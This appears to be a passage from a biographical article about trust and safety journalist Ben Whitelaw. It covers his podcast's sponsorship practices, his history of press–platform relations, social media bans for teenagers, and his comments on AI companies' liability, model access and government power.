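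The hosts reply that sponsorship from within the field is better for listeners than ordinary advertising. Masnick said in 2025 that they were "not looking for salesy conversations" and wanted sponsors to discuss ideas or new research that the audience would find useful. In 2026 he added that the hosts and the sponsor choose the topic together. He accepted that the result was still a form of promotion. Whitelaw argued that a specialist podcast will never attract mattress companies, so its sponsors will be organisations that want to reach trust and safety staff.

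The policy is sensible, if limited, and the hosts label the interviews as sponsored, but they have not always kept to its spirit. In spring 2024, according to the *Ctrl-Alt-Speech* episode notes on Apple Podcasts, Masnick's guest in the sponsored slot was the marketing director of Modulate, which makes voice moderation software. They discussed why it was important for Modulate to work with other companies. That July, Whitelaw interviewed Modulate's chief executive for Techdirt's *Ctrl-Alt-Speech Spotlight*, an entire sponsored episode. A later Spotlight covered another sponsor, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The episode's title called the board an "Essential Institution", a description its critics dispute.

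A larger gap is that the policy covers only the interviews. In setting it out, neither host explained what they do when a sponsor is in the news. They do have a routine for Bluesky, the social network whose board Masnick joined after the podcast began. Whitelaw rings a bell when it comes up, though he admitted in April 2026 that he had not had the bell with him for some weeks. There is also some evidence that sponsorship doesn't stop the hosts from discussing a sponsor, since an episode in early 2026 was titled "Panic! At The Discord".

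Hunsberger's position is harder to manage with a disclosure. She writes a weekly newsletter for people who choose moderation tools, and her employer, Musubi, sells one. Her biography names the company, and few people without a job in the industry could write about it with inside knowledge. But readers can't learn from a disclosure which subjects she avoided because they were awkward for Musubi or flattering to a competitor.

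Smaller ties existed before the podcast. Whitelaw's appeal for members, placed directly under the report on ActiveFence's purchase of Spectrum Labs in September 2023, quoted praise from someone identified only as "Justin". The same words appear in the Buzzsprout biography, which attributes them to Justin Davis, the chief executive of Spectrum Labs. The report was measured, and Whitelaw had probably reused standard text, but readers could not have known that the man recommending the newsletter ran the company in the story above.

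Money from readers and listeners reduces the dependence on sponsors, but many of those people also work in the field. The old biography lists subscribers at Meta, Google, LinkedIn and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. At TrustCon 2025, the head of the profession's association opened the conference with a slide of evidence that trust and safety was winning recognition, including both the newsletter and the podcast. Whitelaw said he was glad to be part of that "ecosystem". He covers it much as a trade journalist covers an industry, with good access and sympathy for the people who do the work. His readers have to look elsewhere for investigations of those people's employers.

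## Views on news media, online platforms and AI

In early 2019, Whitelaw was still undecided whether companies or governments should write the rules, though he had firmer views on how platforms should treat their moderators. Patrick O'Keefe, who interviewed him for Community Signal and had run a martial arts forum for almost 18 years, feared that Facebook's failures would lead to laws that crushed small communities run by one person and some volunteers. Whitelaw agreed that any law should not be a blanket one, since a few large social networks had caused the trouble. He also doubted that legislators could keep up with the internet, or that a service with users in many countries could easily turn one government's law into rules for all its users.

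### Outsourced moderators and Facebook's money

Facebook was then opening an office in Sofia, Bulgaria, where Whitelaw said perhaps 150 outsourced workers would review Turkish posts that had previously gone to Dublin. They would have to apply Facebook's guidelines to difficult cases far from its headquarters. He also cited *The Cleaners*, a documentary about moderators in the Philippines, and said contractors there recruited people off the street with no experience of the work or interest in it. He thought moderators should learn how people behave in a low-risk community before facing anything worse.

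Whitelaw wondered what would happen if someone forced Facebook to stop outsourcing some of its moderation. It would have to give moderators the wages, rights and training of staff, and the cost might make it rethink the platform. This is compatible with his dislike of blanket laws, because very few companies hire moderators on that scale. But a company that had to pay more for each moderator could also employ fewer or automate more of the work. Whitelaw admitted he didn't know whether the change would bring the results he wanted.

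He was more relaxed about money from Facebook, which had just announced $300 million for journalism projects, and he advised publishers to take it and use it to experiment. He blamed media executives for much of the advertising their companies had lost. He also told publishers to be skeptical of Facebook's promises. It had promoted Instant Articles, which displayed publishers' stories inside its own app, as a major source of revenue, but they earned less than ordinary automated advertising.

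### The press and the platforms in three periods

Whitelaw later wrote a chapter on this history for *Trust, Safety, and the Internet We Share*, a collection about how the trust and safety field developed. The foundation attached to the profession's association compiled the book. It was out by late May 2026, when the Global Network Initiative published *GNI Welcomes Release of New “Trust, Safety, and the Internet We Share” Volume* (2026). The book's publisher lists the media among the groups that shaped the field, alongside the outsourcing companies Whitelaw had criticised.

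Whitelaw and Masnick discussed the chapter's argument in a March 2026 episode of Ctrl-Alt-Speech. The chapter divides the relationship between news organisations and platforms into three periods, the first of which, the "Strange Fascination Era", ran from 2003 to 2015. Publishers wanted new readers, and platforms wanted the respectability of well-known newspapers and material that would keep people on their sites. Whitelaw had seen this exchange at The Times, where he gave Twitter a list of the paper's journalists to verify. Facebook offered Instant Articles, and platforms encouraged newsrooms to make video. Reporters went to Twitter to find sources and break news, and their presence drew in other users.

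Masnick remembered understanding Twitter's attraction on the night of the Iowa caucuses in January 2008, the first contest of the American presidential election. CNN was reporting a close race between Hillary Clinton and John Edwards, while people inside the caucus rooms kept writing on Twitter that Barack Obama was winning. CNN reported the same later that night.

According to Whitelaw, publishers took little interest in moderation while the arrangement suited them. They were happy for platforms to concentrate on illegal material such as terrorist content and child sexual abuse images. Hate speech was less clearly defined, and he suspected that many publishers printed some themselves. Masnick corrected him, saying that copyright complaints came before terrorism and that almost all of the older trust and safety staff had started out handling copyright complaints.

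The second period, the "We're Watching You Era", runs from 2016 to 2020. By then, platforms had become part of publishers' business rather than an experiment. Some publishers, such as BuzzFeed, had built themselves largely on visits from Facebook and suffered when it changed what it showed people. Platforms were also taking advertising from the press. After the Brexit referendum, Donald Trump's election and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, publishers began to demand action on misinformation and hate speech. Their reporters also investigated the platforms.

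Whitelaw's main examples are these:

- The Times reported that large companies' advertisements were appearing next to terrorist content. YouTube and other platforms then gave advertisers more control over where their advertisements ran.
- Casey Newton, then at The Verge, described the work of the people who moderate for platforms.
- Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal published the Facebook Files, an investigation of the company's internal workings.

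Whitelaw thinks this reporting led directly to much of the regulation that followed.

Masnick was more critical of the press's motives. He said many journalists wanted something to blame for the two votes of 2016, and social media was an easy choice because anyone could find falsehoods on it. Nobody had shown that it caused either result, and he doubted that it had a large effect. Publishers had earlier blamed Craigslist and then Google for their financial problems. In his view, they had forgotten that their real business was building a community. Many had closed their comment sections or handed them to Facebook, so they had few loyal readers left when visitors from Facebook stopped coming.

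Whether or not social media decided either vote, Whitelaw's account holds if editors feared that it had and changed their coverage as a result. But Masnick's objection affects how much credit the coverage deserves. If the fear was exaggerated, some of the pressure on platforms, and some of the resulting law, was aimed at the wrong problem. Whitelaw did not address this and returned to publishers' dependence on the platforms, where he and Masnick mostly agree.

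In Ctrl-Alt-Speech's summary, the third period, from 2021 to the present, is the "Mask Off Era", when platforms worked less with the media and became less committed to moderation. Whitelaw focuses on Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, got rid of trust and safety staff and suspended journalists from the New York Times, the Washington Post, CNN and Voice of America. Musk later called for long prison sentences for the people behind a report on the CBS programme 60 Minutes. Whitelaw believes this hostility made other companies feel free to behave similarly. Meta withdrew much of its funding for journalism and removed a lot of news and politics from its feeds, which reduced visits to news sites.

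Masnick asked whether there were really two periods. He saw 2021 to 2024 as a time of attempted regulation. In his view, the pretence ended in 2025, when Trump had returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg released a video renouncing much of Meta's earlier moderation, and dealings between governments and companies turned into open threats and favours. Whitelaw replied that platforms' attitude to journalism was a "continuation", though it had become much worse than he expected.

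The two men were dating different things, so both can be right. Whitelaw's dates are still imprecise. He also called the third period the Musk era, but Musk did not own Twitter until late 2022. The Wall Street Journal published the Facebook Files in September 2021, so one of his best examples of the second period falls in the third. "Retreat" describes only what companies were willing to do, and in the same years the European Union and Britain passed laws that required more of them.

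Whitelaw offered no real forecast, although the episode was supposed to discuss what comes next. He had written most of the chapter in 2025, and said that nobody could have foreseen friends of the president taking prominent positions at large American media companies. That development is hard to fit into a history that puts the press on one side and the platforms on the other.

### Journalists as informal moderators

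Whitelaw traces his interest in the subject to cases in which a platform's staff and software leave a harmful post up, and the company removes it only after a journalist finds it and asks for comment. This still happens regularly, and he keeps a running list of cases. It used to happen often to Jason Koebler and Joseph Cox when they worked at Vice, before they helped to found the technology site 404 Media. Whitelaw says this makes journalists unpaid content moderators. He thinks a company that believed in its original decision would defend it, so the removal suggests that something had gone wrong.

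Masnick called this a good story but questioned its accuracy. He argued that a journalist can search for one keyword and find something terrible, and readers see only that failure. The safety team may be looking for 50,000 other keywords and catching most of what they turn up, while people work hard to evade the team. Whitelaw accepted that these teams had not received enough credit.

The list is good evidence that journalists' emails get some posts removed. When a post has been up for weeks and disappears within hours of a journalist's email, the email is the most likely reason. But because the list includes only successes, it can't show how often platforms refuse, or how many similar posts they remove without being asked. Removing one post also doesn't mean that the platform has changed its rule. The company may already have had a good rule and not seen the post, in which case the journalist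 did the same job as a user who reports a post, but with a much better chance of an answer.

Whitelaw interviewed about a dozen trust and safety workers for a separate project a couple of years before the episode. They consistently told him that media coverage influenced platforms' policies as well as individual cases. They said staff passed articles around the company and used them to persuade their bosses to provide more resources or change how the company dealt with a particular harm. He counts the media as one of four pressures on a platform, along with regulators, advertisers and rival companies.

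This is more useful than the list because it explains how an article can change a decision. People inside the company already wanted the change, and the article gave them an argument their managers would listen to. But a dozen people are too few to show how often this happens, and Whitelaw did not say on the podcast which companies they worked for or which policies had changed. People would also be likely to remember an article that had helped them win an argument. A stronger test would be to take a set of dated rule changes and check what the press, advertisers and regulators had been doing in the months before each one.

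The Times investigation comes closest to such a case because it had an identifiable result, but the paper did not persuade YouTube by itself. Its report alarmed advertisers, who could withdraw their money. Whitelaw's four pressures often work through one another like this, so it is hard to say how much any of them achieved alone.

By the end of the episode he had softened the claim, saying that the connection between coverage and platforms' behaviour was not necessarily causal. His main point was that good, nuanced coverage matters, and that it should criticise platforms when they deserve it while recognising how difficult safety work is at their scale. He offered his newsletter and the podcast as attempts at such coverage. The conclusion is therefore convenient for him, but it also incorporates much of Masnick's objection.

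### Social media bans for teenagers

By 2026 governments were writing many of the rules themselves, which settled part of the question that had left Whitelaw undecided in 2019. In April, in the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode *The Silence of the LLMs*, he compared two European approaches to child safety. Estonia's education minister had rejected a social media ban for children and wanted the EU to use its existing laws against the big American companies. In the same week the European Commission launched an app that let people prove their age, and presented it as a way to hold platforms accountable. Whitelaw pointed out that the app also gave parents, teachers and carers more of the work. He said it felt like a stopgap that let the EU claim a success without a deeper quarrel with the United States.

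Britain went further in June, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that children under 16 would lose access to TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Facebook, X and YouTube from spring 2027. Whitelaw discussed the plan that week in the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode *Close Your Apps and Think of England* with Jen Weedon, who had worked at Meta for more than eight years and now teaches trust and safety at Columbia University. He said that the plan offered very little detail to judge, and that there was no strong evidence that Australia's ban, in force since the previous December, dealt with the causes of parents' concern.

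The reaction to the policy interested Whitelaw more than the policy itself. Campaigning parents were jubilant, while policy experts worried about enforcement and side effects. He had written in his newsletter that watching this left him disorientated. It reminded him of Brexit, with experts telling people who felt unheard why what they wanted could not be done. He respected the campaigners for getting so many people to take part in a government consultation.

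He thought the government had missed a chance to involve children. By his figures, only 13,000 or 14,000 of the consultation's 116,000 responses came from children, about 12%. Yet when reporters interviewed children after the announcement, the children disagreed with one another and gave strong reasons. His argument for involving them is close to what he had promoted at the Engaged Journalism Accelerator. He did not say whether Britain should drop the ban.

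### AI companies and their power

Whitelaw discusses AI much as he discusses platforms, talking more about how the companies present themselves and who gets to use their products than about how the systems work. In the April episode, he introduced the subject with a remark about people at AI companies who "purport to care about" online safety but are not always so interested in being liable for what their models produce.

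He was referring to an Illinois bill that would protect AI developers from some liability for mass-casualty events, such as an attack by someone who had used a model to make a biological weapon. OpenAI supported the bill and its competitor Anthropic opposed it. Masnick, who supplied most of the analysis, said a cynical reading was that Anthropic wanted liability for commercial reasons, because it could afford lawsuits that would ruin smaller competitors. A kinder reading, he said, was that Anthropic believed liability would lead to safer models. Whitelaw agreed that large companies will support regulation when they expect it to help their business, but he did not say whether the bill was a good idea.

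A communications specialist in trust and safety had told Whitelaw that people would one day study Anthropic as an example of how to present yourself. He contrasted the company with OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had just been the subject of a long New Yorker profile about whether people should trust him. Whitelaw said nobody was asking that about Anthropic's Dario Amodei. When Masnick said people were, Whitelaw changed his claim to "not to the same degree". He added that a good public story also helps to keep employees content, and compared Anthropic's approach with the way Google and Facebook had managed their message in the social media years. He left open whether Anthropic deserved its reputation.

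Whitelaw was uneasy about who had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos was very good at finding security flaws in software, so the company had first given it to selected organisations that could use it to fix them. Whitelaw pointed out that the average person would not call all of JPMorgan Chase, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cisco trusted, and that they had already had years to fix their products. Masnick answered that all software has hidden flaws, and that he would blame a company for ignoring a known flaw but never for missing one that was hard to find. Mythos had found a flaw that was more than 20 years old. Masnick's argument is stronger, because a repair protects users whatever anyone thinks of the software's owner. But Whitelaw was right to question the word "trusted", since a private company had decided who qualified.

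Two months later, Whitelaw was concerned about a government's power over an AI model. According to Weedon, Anthropic had released Fable, a model related to Mythos, with added safeguards. The Trump administration said that users could get around them and demanded that the company cut off foreign nationals. Weedon said Anthropic had no practical way to do that and withdrew the model from everyone. Whitelaw compared this to India's temporary block on Telegram after a leak of medical exam papers. He called both good examples of governments misusing the points where they can cut off a service, a problem Masnick had described.

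More than 100 people, many of them security experts, had signed an open letter asking the administration to set out a process for evaluating models. Whitelaw called it "a very good letter". He said nobody wanted a world in which a government could recall a model the way this one had. His position is clearer than the one he held on platforms in 2019, but compatible with it. He wants the government to lead in setting standards, and objects when it acts without explaining them. He did not say whether he would accept a recall that followed a published process.

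Whitelaw and Weedon also discussed AI slop, the cheaply mass-produced material that AI tools make and recommendation systems spread. Weedon had helped to write a report warning that the term, like "fake news", could come to mean whatever the speaker wanted. Whitelaw focused on the platforms' responsibility, saying that Meta's apps now encourage people to generate such images and that nobody knows how they affect users' attention.

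Whitelaw mostly asked questions about Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Masnick reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Whitelaw asked if this explained why xAI had first limited the tool to paying customers and then withdrawn it from them too, and Masnick thought it did. If so, app stores belong on Whitelaw's list of pressures that change how platforms behave.

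Whitelaw does not appear to have stated a position on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, or on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode *Deus vs. Machina* (2026) covered Pope Leo XIV's warnings about AI, and *Cupertino d'État* covered an essay by Amodei on AI policy, but the choice of stories is weak evidence of what either host believes. When discussing the Illinois bill's reference to mass deaths, Whitelaw talked about the companies' motives and did not say how seriously he took the danger.
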